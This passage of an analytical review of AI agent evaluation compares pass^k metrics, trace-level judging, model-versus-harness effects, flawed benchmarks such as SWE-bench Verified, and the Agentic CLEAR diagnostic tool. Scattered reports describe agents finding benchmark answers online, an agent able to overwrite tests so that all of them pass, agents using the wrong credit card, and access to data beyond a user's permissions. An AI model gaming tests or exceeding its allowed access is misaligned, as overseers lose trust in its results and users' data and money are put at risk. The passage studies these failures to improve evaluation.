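so it succeeds in all eight runs only about 43% of the time. A different measure with a confusingly similar name, pass@k, counts a task as solved if at least one of the k runs succeeds. For the same agent, pass@8 is almost 100%. That is the useful number for a programmer who can test the code and try again, while an airline with thousands of customers should care more about pass^k.

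The 43% figure holds only if every task is equally hard for the agent. An agent that always succeeded on nine tasks out of ten and always failed on the tenth would also average 90%, but its pass^8 would be 90%. Real agents fall somewhere between these two cases. *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Agent Evaluation*, published in ICLR Blogposts, cites a τ-Bench result in which GPT-4 succeeded in about 61% of single runs but had a pass^8 of only about 25%. If the tasks had been equally hard, its pass^8 would have been 0.61⁸, or about 2%. GPT-4 must therefore have been fairly dependable on some tasks and erratic on many others.

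A high consistency score means little if the test is faulty. The agent that does nothing is perfectly consistent, so its pass^k on the airline tasks is 38% for any k. That is higher than GPT-4's 25%, although the two figures may cover different tasks.

### Answers, steps and traces

Much of the survey's practical advice concerns which parts of an agent's run to judge. Checking only the final answer is quick and cheap, which suits monitoring large numbers of runs, but it gives little idea of what went wrong. Checking each step can locate the error. For instance, a program or an LLM judge can assess whether the agent chose the right tool and filled in the right parameters. But steps depend on one another, so an agent can use the cancellation tool correctly and still make a bad mistake by cancelling a booking before checking that the new flight has seats.

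Judging the whole trace can catch this. Some tools compare the trace with a reference, such as "look up the booking, find a seat, cancel, rebook". An exact comparison would fail an agent that sensibly looked for a seat before looking up the booking. A comparison that ignores order would pass that agent, but it would also pass one that cancelled before looking for a seat. An LLM judge can instead read the trace without a reference, which is more flexible but adds the judge's own errors.

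Of the eight developer tools compared in the survey, seven could assess single steps and three could assess traces. Yehudai and colleagues found that the tools could not identify the root causes of failures across large numbers of runs. Yehudai's work on Agentic CLEAR addresses this gap.

In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) provide data that a survey can't. They tested nine models on nine benchmarks in 21,730 runs and used language models to search some of the logs. On two benchmarks, even successful runs almost always included a failed tool call, so scoring agents by their faulty steps would have penalized nearly every success. Runs in which the agent corrected such a mistake were 1.5 to 4 times as likely to succeed, which suggests that what an agent does after an error matters more than whether it makes one.

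The logs also showed behavior that the final scores hid. In eight cases, agents found the benchmark's answers online, and some agents booked flights with the wrong credit card. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues go further than the survey and argue that pass-or-fail results aren't credible without log analysis. El Filali and Bedar (2026) similarly argue in *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* that static benchmarks and overall scores obscure how agents behave. This later work supports the survey's call for finer-grained measures.

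### Trends and proposals

Yehudai and colleagues see benchmark tasks becoming harder and more realistic, and researchers increasingly updating benchmarks instead of leaving them fixed. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) describes an even more realistic test, in which an agent built a simple breathing-exercise app and got it into Apple's App Store. People had to intervene five times, four of them because of Apple's rules or technical faults. Development and submission took about 45 minutes and cost $25. The agent then spent about $975 over ten days checking whether Apple had made a decision. One such run isn't enough to rank agents, but it revealed wasteful spending that few benchmarks would have found.

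The survey ends with five priorities for research: finer-grained measures, cost, automation, safety and compliance, and separating the model from the harness. Only the last is new in the 2026 version. The paragraphs on the other four changed little, although other researchers had made progress on some of those priorities by then. The revision also added the section with the table of benchmarks and the definition of pass^k, an account of the literature search, and a list of recommended benchmarks.

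On cost, both versions credit *AI Agents That Matter*. In that study, Kapoor and colleagues compared elaborate programming agents with simple methods on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems. One simple method called the model up to five times, with slightly more randomness each time, until the code passed the example tests. It was about as accurate as the best of the elaborate agents, one of which cost more than 50 times as much. Retrying works because a model with a 60% chance of solving a problem has a 99% chance over five independent attempts, if failures can be detected. Accuracy alone therefore can't show whether an agent's design is good.

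The Holistic Agent Leaderboard has since measured cost on all nine of its benchmarks. The most expensive model was among those with the best accuracy for their price on only one benchmark. More reasoning effort, which usually costs more, did not raise accuracy in 21 of 36 comparisons. The survey recommends the leaderboard but doesn't use these results in its paragraph on cost.

Another argument for automation is that it costs less. In *Agent-as-a-Judge*, Zhuge, Zhao and colleagues (2024) had an agent evaluate the work of other agents for $30.58, and estimated that people would have cost $1,297.50 at $15 an hour. Experts usually earn more than that, so the real saving may be larger. But cheaper verdicts may still not be good enough, as the earlier results on LLM judges showed. The quality of automatically generated tasks is also uncertain. The survey cites the high correlation between results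 on IntellAgent, which generates customer-service tests, and results on τ-Bench, but this is encouraging only to the extent that τ-Bench is itself a good test.

Mohammadi and colleagues also want cheaper and more automated evaluation, but they give safety a larger place, making it one of the four main objectives in their classification, alongside behaviour, capabilities and reliability. They also discuss a requirement that matters a great deal to companies, that an agent should see only what the person it works for may see. If an agent answers a junior employee's question correctly by using payroll data the employee isn't allowed to see, it has failed, but a test that checks only the answer would pass it.

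ST-WebAgentBench, which the survey cites, gives a web agent a set of company policies and measures whether it completes its tasks without breaking them. According to ICLR Blogposts, many agents complete web tasks but ignore critical safety rules. Mohammadi and colleagues say a company may still need private test cases based on its actual policies.

### Separating the model from the harness

An agent's score reflects both its model and its harness, so Yehudai and colleagues want researchers to vary each while holding the other fixed. They name two systems that begin to do this, Harbor and Exgentic. Three of the survey's authors, including Yehudai, also worked on Exgentic, so they have some stake in this recommendation, but the evidence that scores mix the two effects comes from other sources.

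*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* reports that, on a web benchmark, GPT-5 with the SeeAct harness cost $171 and Claude Sonnet 4 with the Browser-Use harness cost $1,577, though their accuracy differed by only two percentage points. Both the model and the harness changed, so this comparison can't show which was responsible for the difference in cost. A cleaner test kept the models the same and compared a harness built for the benchmark with a general one. The specialised harness did better in 9 of 12 cases on a benchmark about reproducing research and in 11 of 12 on a small version of SWE-bench Verified.

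Kapoor and colleagues also found that Claude models did better with Browser-Use and OpenAI's models with SeeAct. This limits how well a model's effect on the score can be separated from the harness's. Suppose model A scores 60% in one harness and 50% in another, and model B scores 50% and 60%. Testing all four combinations reveals the pattern, but which model is better still depends on the harness. For a company choosing an agent, the combined score may be more useful.

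### How the recommended benchmarks have aged

The survey recommends giving priority to benchmarks that are popular, well maintained and in line with what leading developers report. These criteria are sensible for comparing a new agent with existing ones, but they don't guarantee that a benchmark measures what it should. The blog post on faulty benchmarks reports severe problems in 8 of the 10 benchmarks the researchers examined. At least four of the eight benchmarks in the survey's table have known faults. Besides τ-Bench, these are SWE-Lancer, where an agent could overwrite the tests and pass them all, WebArena, which accepted "45 + 8 minutes" when the right answer was 63, and SWE-bench Verified, whose tests missed some bugs. The survey cites this research as a reason to verify metrics, but doesn't warn readers about the individual faults.

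SWE-bench Verified is the most outdated benchmark in the survey. The survey calls it the "gold standard" for coding agents, while noting that top scores of about 80% leave little room for improvement. In February 2026, five months before the survey's publication, OpenAI announced in *Why We No Longer Evaluate SWE-bench Verified* that it would stop reporting scores on the benchmark. OpenAI had examined the 27.6% of tasks that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of them, or about 82 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, had tests that rejected correct solutions.

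By June, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had reached 95.5%, according to R&D World (2026). That is about 22 failures, so the model must have passed at least 60 of the flawed tasks. It may have passed some of them because it is good at guessing what a test requires. But OpenAI found that models did better on problems they had seen in training, because they knew details that the task descriptions left out.

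The survey recommends SWE-bench Pro as a harder test but gives contradictory figures for the best performance on it, below 25% in the main text and around 46% in the appendix. The lower figure probably dates from the benchmark's launch, when the best model scored 23.3%, according to Scale Labs. OpenAI reports that the top score rose from there to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI had also recommended the benchmark but withdrew its recommendation after finding that 30% of the tasks were broken, according to *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong. The post describes a separate audit that puts the share of unsolvable tasks at 15% to 24%.

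In November 2026, Morph (2026), a company that sells coding tools, listed two top scores for SWE-bench Pro. Muse Spark 1.1 scored highest in Scale's standard harness, at 61.5%, while the highest score in a collection of developers' own figures was 89.9%, for Claude Opus 5.5. Because these are different models, it is unclear how much of the 28-point gap comes from the harness.

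## Experiments that compare agents and diagnose their errors

Researchers have to run the same models in several harnesses on the same tasks to learn how much of a gap in agent performance comes from the harness. *General Agent Evaluation*, a 2026 study by Bandel, Yehudai and colleagues, did this for general-purpose agents, which are meant to work in unfamiliar settings without special preparation. The study has a workshop version with six authors and a preprint with fifteen, and the team later extended its results from three backbone models to five.

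### Connecting any agent to any benchmark

Most agents and benchmarks are incompatible, as Bandel, Yehudai and Shmueli-Scheuer explain in *Ready For General Agents?*, a 2026 post on ICLR's blog. τ-Bench is designed for agents that exchange messages with a customer, WebArena for agents that click and type on web pages, and TerminalBench for agents that run commands on a computer. A chat agent can't click, so someone has to write extra code to connect it to WebArena.

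That code involves choices that can change the score. SWE-bench gives an agent a software issue but no standard instructions for submitting the fix, so each team writes its own. τ-Bench includes instructions in its reference agent, but they tell the agent both to follow company policy and to produce valid JSON, a data format. An agent that acts by writing Python needs the policy instruction but not the JSON one.

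Bandel and colleagues advise against solving this by making every agent use an existing standard such as the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects agents to tools. Agents are still changing quickly, and a test that depends on one protocol can't fairly compare it with others. Support for MCP was also patchy. All five agent frameworks they checked could use its tools, but only one could use its data resources and only one could use its prompt templates.

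Their alternative, the Unified Protocol, describes every problem as a task, a context and a set of permitted actions. For an airline, the task might be to handle a customer's request, the context would include the refund rules, and the actions would include looking up a booking and replying. An adapter then presents these actions in the form each agent already uses, such as Python functions or MCP tools. Connecting five agents to six benchmarks takes 30 pieces of code if each pair is connected separately, but 11 with a shared format, one for each agent and each benchmark.

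Exgentic is the software that runs these experiments. The user types a command naming a benchmark, an agent and a model, and the program installs the benchmark, runs the agent and saves the score, the cost and a record of every step. By default it stops a run after 100 steps or 100 actions. The same limit applies to every agent, but it could penalise a harness that works in many small steps.

The adapters can also introduce errors, and *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (Liu, 2026) shows that such errors can be large. On the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a general agent scored 13 points below a purpose-built harness on the database tasks of an airline benchmark. The general agent often ended its conversations in a way that never triggered the grading program, so only about half of its runs were graded and the rest counted as failures. When Liu graded the missing runs by the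 benchmark's own rule, the gap closed. Liu did not audit Exgentic, but recommends, among other checks, reporting the share of runs that were graded. Exgentic's published results include a similar figure, the share of runs that finished.

### Scores and costs

The original experiment tested five agents with each of three backbone models (Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro) on six benchmarks, for a total of 90 combinations. Here "agent" means the harness, since the model varies. The team did not tune any agent for a particular benchmark. ReAct is a simple loop in which the model reasons, acts and observes the result. With "shortlisting", the harness first selects the tools that seem relevant.

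These were the top five in the Open Agent Leaderboard post of May 2026. The last column divides the cost per task by the success rate:

| Agent | Model | Success | Cost per task | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Solo | Claude Opus 4.5 | 73% | $8.54 | $11.70 |
| Claude Code | Claude Opus 4.5 | 67% | $8.03 | $11.99 |
| Smolagent | Claude Opus 4.5 | 66% | $4.39 | $6.65 |
| ReAct with shortlisting | Gemini 3 Pro | 62% | $0.66 | $1.06 |
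| ReAct with shortlisting | Claude Opus 4.5 | 62% | $3.78 | $6.10 |

With Opus, switching the harness changed the score by 11 points and more than doubled the cost. Switching the model with ReAct and shortlisting made the agent almost six times as expensive without changing the score. The Gemini agent is probably a better choice than the winner for anyone who can easily detect failures and tolerate them.

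Failed runs cost 20% to 54% more than successful ones, presumably because agents keep trying before they give up. If an agent succeeds 60% of the time, and a success costs $1 and a failure $1.50, half of the money is spent on failures.

The team later added DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5, two open-weight models, which anyone can download. This brought the number of combinations to 150, which matches the size of the results file of 18 May. The two models averaged 18 to 29 points below the leading closed models. All five models are now outdated, so the ranking is less useful than the comparison of harnesses. A newer test, ShellBench, gives agents 100 everyday tasks with emails, receipts and spreadsheets. Even agents with leading models fail about four in ten of these tasks, Rubio-Licht (2026) reported in *OpenClaw offers an agent reality check*.

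### The effects of model and harness

In a hypothetical example, two models each run in two harnesses, one plain and one with shortlisting. Here are two sets of results that the experiment might produce:

| | Plain | With shortlisting | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| First case, model A | 60% | 70% | 10 |
| First case, model B | 40% | 50% | 10 |
| Second case, model A | 65% | 65% | 0 |
| Second case, model B | 35% | 55% | 20 |

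In the first case, A beats B by 20 points in either harness, and shortlisting adds 10 points for either model. A researcher who tested A only in the plain harness and B only with shortlisting would see a gap of 10 points, half the actual difference between the models.

In the second case, model A still leads by 20 points on average, and shortlisting still adds 10. But only B benefits from shortlisting, so the average gain is wrong for both models. Statisticians call this an interaction. It is harder to measure than an average effect because it is a difference between two differences. With a separate set of 100 tasks behind each score, its margin of error would be about 19 points, almost as large as the interaction. Running all the agents on the same tasks reduces this error, though by how much depends on the tasks.

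The leaderboard team found that shortlisting helped every model and made some otherwise failing combinations usable. This looks more like the second case, in which the gains are largest where the agent was struggling. It is also the clearest result about harnesses, because the two versions of ReAct differ in only one component. Claude Code and Smolagent differ in many ways, including their prompts, so we can't tell which difference explains the gap between them. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) tested six models in four set-ups on four safety benchmarks. It has the same limitation, because its design can't separate the effect of a harness's structure from that of the prompts inside it.

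Running every pair of model and harness on every benchmark also helps distinguish a harness that is good in general from one that just suits a particular benchmark. Results from a single benchmark can't separate the two, a problem that *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) describes in statistical terms. Other studies have used similar designs. For example, *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) also varies model and harness independently on a fixed set of tasks.

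The team concludes that the choice of model is still the dominant factor. This is plausible, but it depends on which models and harnesses were tested. Adding two weaker models increases the spread between models without changing the harnesses. With three models of nearly equal strength and one very poor harness, the harness would probably have looked more important. With three models, or even five, the result applies to this selection and may not hold for agents in general.

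The six benchmarks are also less varied than they appear, because three are the airline, retail and telecom parts of the same customer-service benchmark. If all six count equally, those three make up half of the average. A fourth is SWE-bench Verified, which has known faulty tests.

### General or specialised agents

The study is part of a larger argument for agents that can adapt to new environments, from terminals and websites to biological and physical settings. Bandel, Yehudai and six co-authors (2026) make this argument in *Position: Agentic Systems Should be General*. They think narrow benchmarks hold back such agents by rewarding systems that work in only one environment, and they want protocols and tests to prioritize adaptability.

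The ICLR post provides the numbers. It compares small, general harnesses with large ones built for a single field:

| Field | Agent | Score | Cost per task | Lines of code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science | ASTA-v0 (specialised) | 53% | $3.40 | over 13,768 |
| Science | ReAct (general) | 44% | $0.31 | 358 |
| Software | SWE-Agent (specialised) | 67% | about $2.50 | 4,161 |
| Software | Mini SWE-Agent (general) | 65% | $0.37 | 131 |

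The software comparison is stronger because both agents used Claude 4 Sonnet. In the science comparison, ReAct used GPT-5 and ASTA-v0 used a mixture of mostly older models, so a better model may have made up for ReAct's simpler harness.

The specialised agents still scored higher in both fields, but whether they are worth the extra money depends on the value of each success. On 100 software tasks, the specialised agent costs about $213 more and solves two more, or about $106 per extra success. On 100 science tasks, it costs $309 more and solves nine more, or about $34 per extra success. A company might pay $106 to fix a serious bug. These figures leave out the cost of building and maintaining the larger system, which is a large part of the argument for general agents.

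According to the Open Agent Leaderboard team, general agents matched or beat the best specialised systems on most of the six benchmarks. The comparison somewhat favours the general agents. It takes the best general score on each benchmark, so the scores may come from different agents, and it does not hold the model fixed. Claude Code also started as a coding tool, so software tasks were not new to it.

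CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce published research, provides better evidence. In earlier results from Princeton University's Holistic Agent Leaderboard, the specialised harness usually did better. The maintainers then ran Claude Opus 4.5 in a harness based on Claude Code, which did far better than the specialised one, especially after they corrected a few grading errors by hand. The leaderboard now lists the benchmark as solved. A harness that helps one generation of models may therefore hinder the next, although specialised agents could still have an advantage where a job depends on rules or tools that a general agent handles badly.

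### From CLEAR to Agentic CLEAR

Scores like these don't explain why a run failed, so Yehudai's other project of 2026 automates some of the work of reading traces.

It builds on an earlier tool for single answers, which Yehudai, Eden and colleagues (2025) described in *CLEAR*. An LLM judge scores each answer and writes a criticism of it. The software then groups similar criticisms into a short list of problems and counts how often each occurs. For Mixtral 8x7B on school mathematics problems, the judge found no problem in 78.4% of the answers, calculation errors in 13.2% and misread questions in 11.8%. An answer can have more than one problem.

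Twelve AI practitioners and researchers tried CLEAR and gave it average ratings of 4.25 for saving time and 3.83 for trustworthiness. Some found its descriptions vague. The study recorded their opinions of the tool but did not measure whether they found more errors with it or whether those errors were real.

*Agentic CLEAR*, by Yehudai, Eden and Shmueli-Scheuer (2026), extends the method from answers to traces. The judge examines each trace in three ways:

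1. It reads the input and output of every call to a language model, and scores and criticises that step.
2. It reads the whole trace and assesses both the work and the final result.
3. It reads only the task, writes a list of requirements (a rubric), and then checks which of them the trace meets.

The software then groups the criticisms of single steps by node, a component of the agent such as its planner, and lists the problems for each node. It also groups the criticisms of whole traces with the rubric results to list problems for the whole system. Each problem links back to the steps or traces that led to it.

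For example, the researchers ran it on 417 traces of CUGA, an agent with many components, doing everyday tasks in AppWorld. At the system level, one common problem was stopping before the end of a task, such as filling a shopping cart without checking out. At the node level, the planner, which divides tasks into smaller ones, often left out the final action. This could plausibly explain why the agent stopped early, and it shows a developer where to look. But the evidence shows only that the two problems occur in the same set of traces. Establishing the cause would require fixing the planner and running the agent again, which Yehudai and colleagues did not do.

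They applied the tool to 1,129 traces from seven combinations of agent, model and benchmark, using two judges, GPT-5 and the open-weight OSS-120B. Wasted tool calls, poor recovery from errors, unfinished work and badly formatted output occurred across tasks. Other problems depended on the task, such as unchecked sources in research questions and broken patches in programming.

When the researchers changed only the backbone model, most of the problems stayed the same, but GPT-4.1 tended to give up after errors and Claude 4.5 Sonnet tended to contradict itself. The findings also depended on which model was the judge. GPT-5's descriptions of problems averaged 130 characters and often concerned faulty reasoning or missing checks, while OSS-120B's averaged 67 characters and were more generic. Two developers who used different judges on the same traces could therefore end up fixing different problems.

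### Agreement with human labels

To check the findings, the team used 117 traces from TRAIL, a dataset in which people labelled the agents' errors. They kept the 12 error categories for reasoning and planning, which cover 94% of the labels. Claude Opus 4.6 matched the problems the tool found to these categories, and the researchers verified the matches. The 15 problems that GPT-5 found covered all 12 categories, two of them only through partial matches.

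A harder test is whether the tool finds the right categories in the right traces. The measure is F1, which combines precision P (the share of the tool's labels that people also gave) with recall R (the share of people's labels that the tool found):

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Micro F1 pools all the labels, so common errors dominate the score. Macro F1 averages the scores of the 12 categories, so rare categories count as much as common ones.

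| Method | Micro F1 | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Random, at the true frequencies | 0.342 | 0.288 |
| Always the four most common categories | 0.459 | 0.199 |
| OSS-120B, full and partial matches | 0.427 | 0.374 |
| GPT-5, full matches only | 0.467 | 0.368 |
| GPT-5, full and partial matches | 0.497 | 0.459 |

The paper's abstract calls this "strong alignment", which seems too generous. GPT-5 scored barely above the fixed guess on micro F1, and OSS-120B scored below it. GPT-5's lead on macro F1 looks more convincing, but the comparison omits another simple strategy, reporting every category in every trace.

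The table allows a rough estimate of how well reporting every error category for every trace would score. If the random method reports each category as often as people did, its macro F1 equals the average share of traces with a given error, about 29%. Reporting everything would then have a precision of 0.288 and a recall of 1, for a micro F1 of 0.447. Its macro F1 would be slightly lower, around 0.43. GPT-5's scores of 0.497 and 0.459 are only a little better, and OSS-120B's are worse. The tool therefore seems good at listing the kinds of error in a collection of traces, but much less reliable at identifying which trace contains which error.

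The researchers also judged their own tool and compared it with simple guesses instead of rival tools. A fairer test would have people who did not build the tool do the matching, and would also compare it with a plain LLM judge given the categories in advance.

### Predicting success

The final test was whether the tool's scores predict which runs succeeded. The measure is the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen successful run gets a higher score than a randomly chosen failed one. Guessing gives 0.5. With GPT-5 as the judge, the results were:

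| Benchmark | Agent and model | Traces | Average of steps | Whole trace | Rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld | CUGA, GPT-4o | 417 | 0.823 | 0.890 | 0.828 |
| GAIA | HAL Generalist, Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 165 | 0.632 | 0.720 | 0.566 |
| GAIA | HAL Generalist, GPT-4.1 | 165 | 0.742 | 0.848 | 0.597 |
| GAIA | HF DeepResearch, Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 165 | 0.546 | 0.716 | 0.571 |
| GAIA | HF DeepResearch, o3 | 117 | 0.706 | 0.819 | 0.736 |
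| SWE-bench Verified Mini | HAL Generalist, Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 50 | 0.779 | 0.803 | 0.524 |
| τ-Bench, airline | HAL Generalist, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 50 | 0.529 | 0.554 | 0.597 |

Judging the whole trace worked best in six of the seven settings, with an average AUC of 0.76, compared with 0.68 for judging steps and 0.63 for judging with rubrics. These results are better evidence for the tool than the match with human labels, because the success labels came independently from the benchmarks.

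On GAIA, both judges predicted success better when the agent used an OpenAI model than when it used Claude. Both judges are also OpenAI models, so they may be better at assessing the style of a related model. GPT-4.1 and o3 may also have made more obvious mistakes than the newer Claude model. Testing a Claude judge would help separate the two explanations.

The airline result is no better than chance, since a judge guessing at random on 50 traces could easily score anywhere from 0.34 to 0.66. Yehudai and colleagues found one reason the rubrics were weak. In many customer-service tasks, the agent should refuse the request because it breaks company policy, but the model that writes the rubric is given only the request, so the rubric rewards the agent for granting it.

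The benchmark's labels may also have lowered the judge's score. These traces come from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's general agent. If some of the 50 are among the ungraded runs that Liu found, a judge would lose points for correctly recognising a success. Liu also found saved traces that recorded the grading program's actions as the agent's own, so the judge may have criticised some agents for actions they never took.
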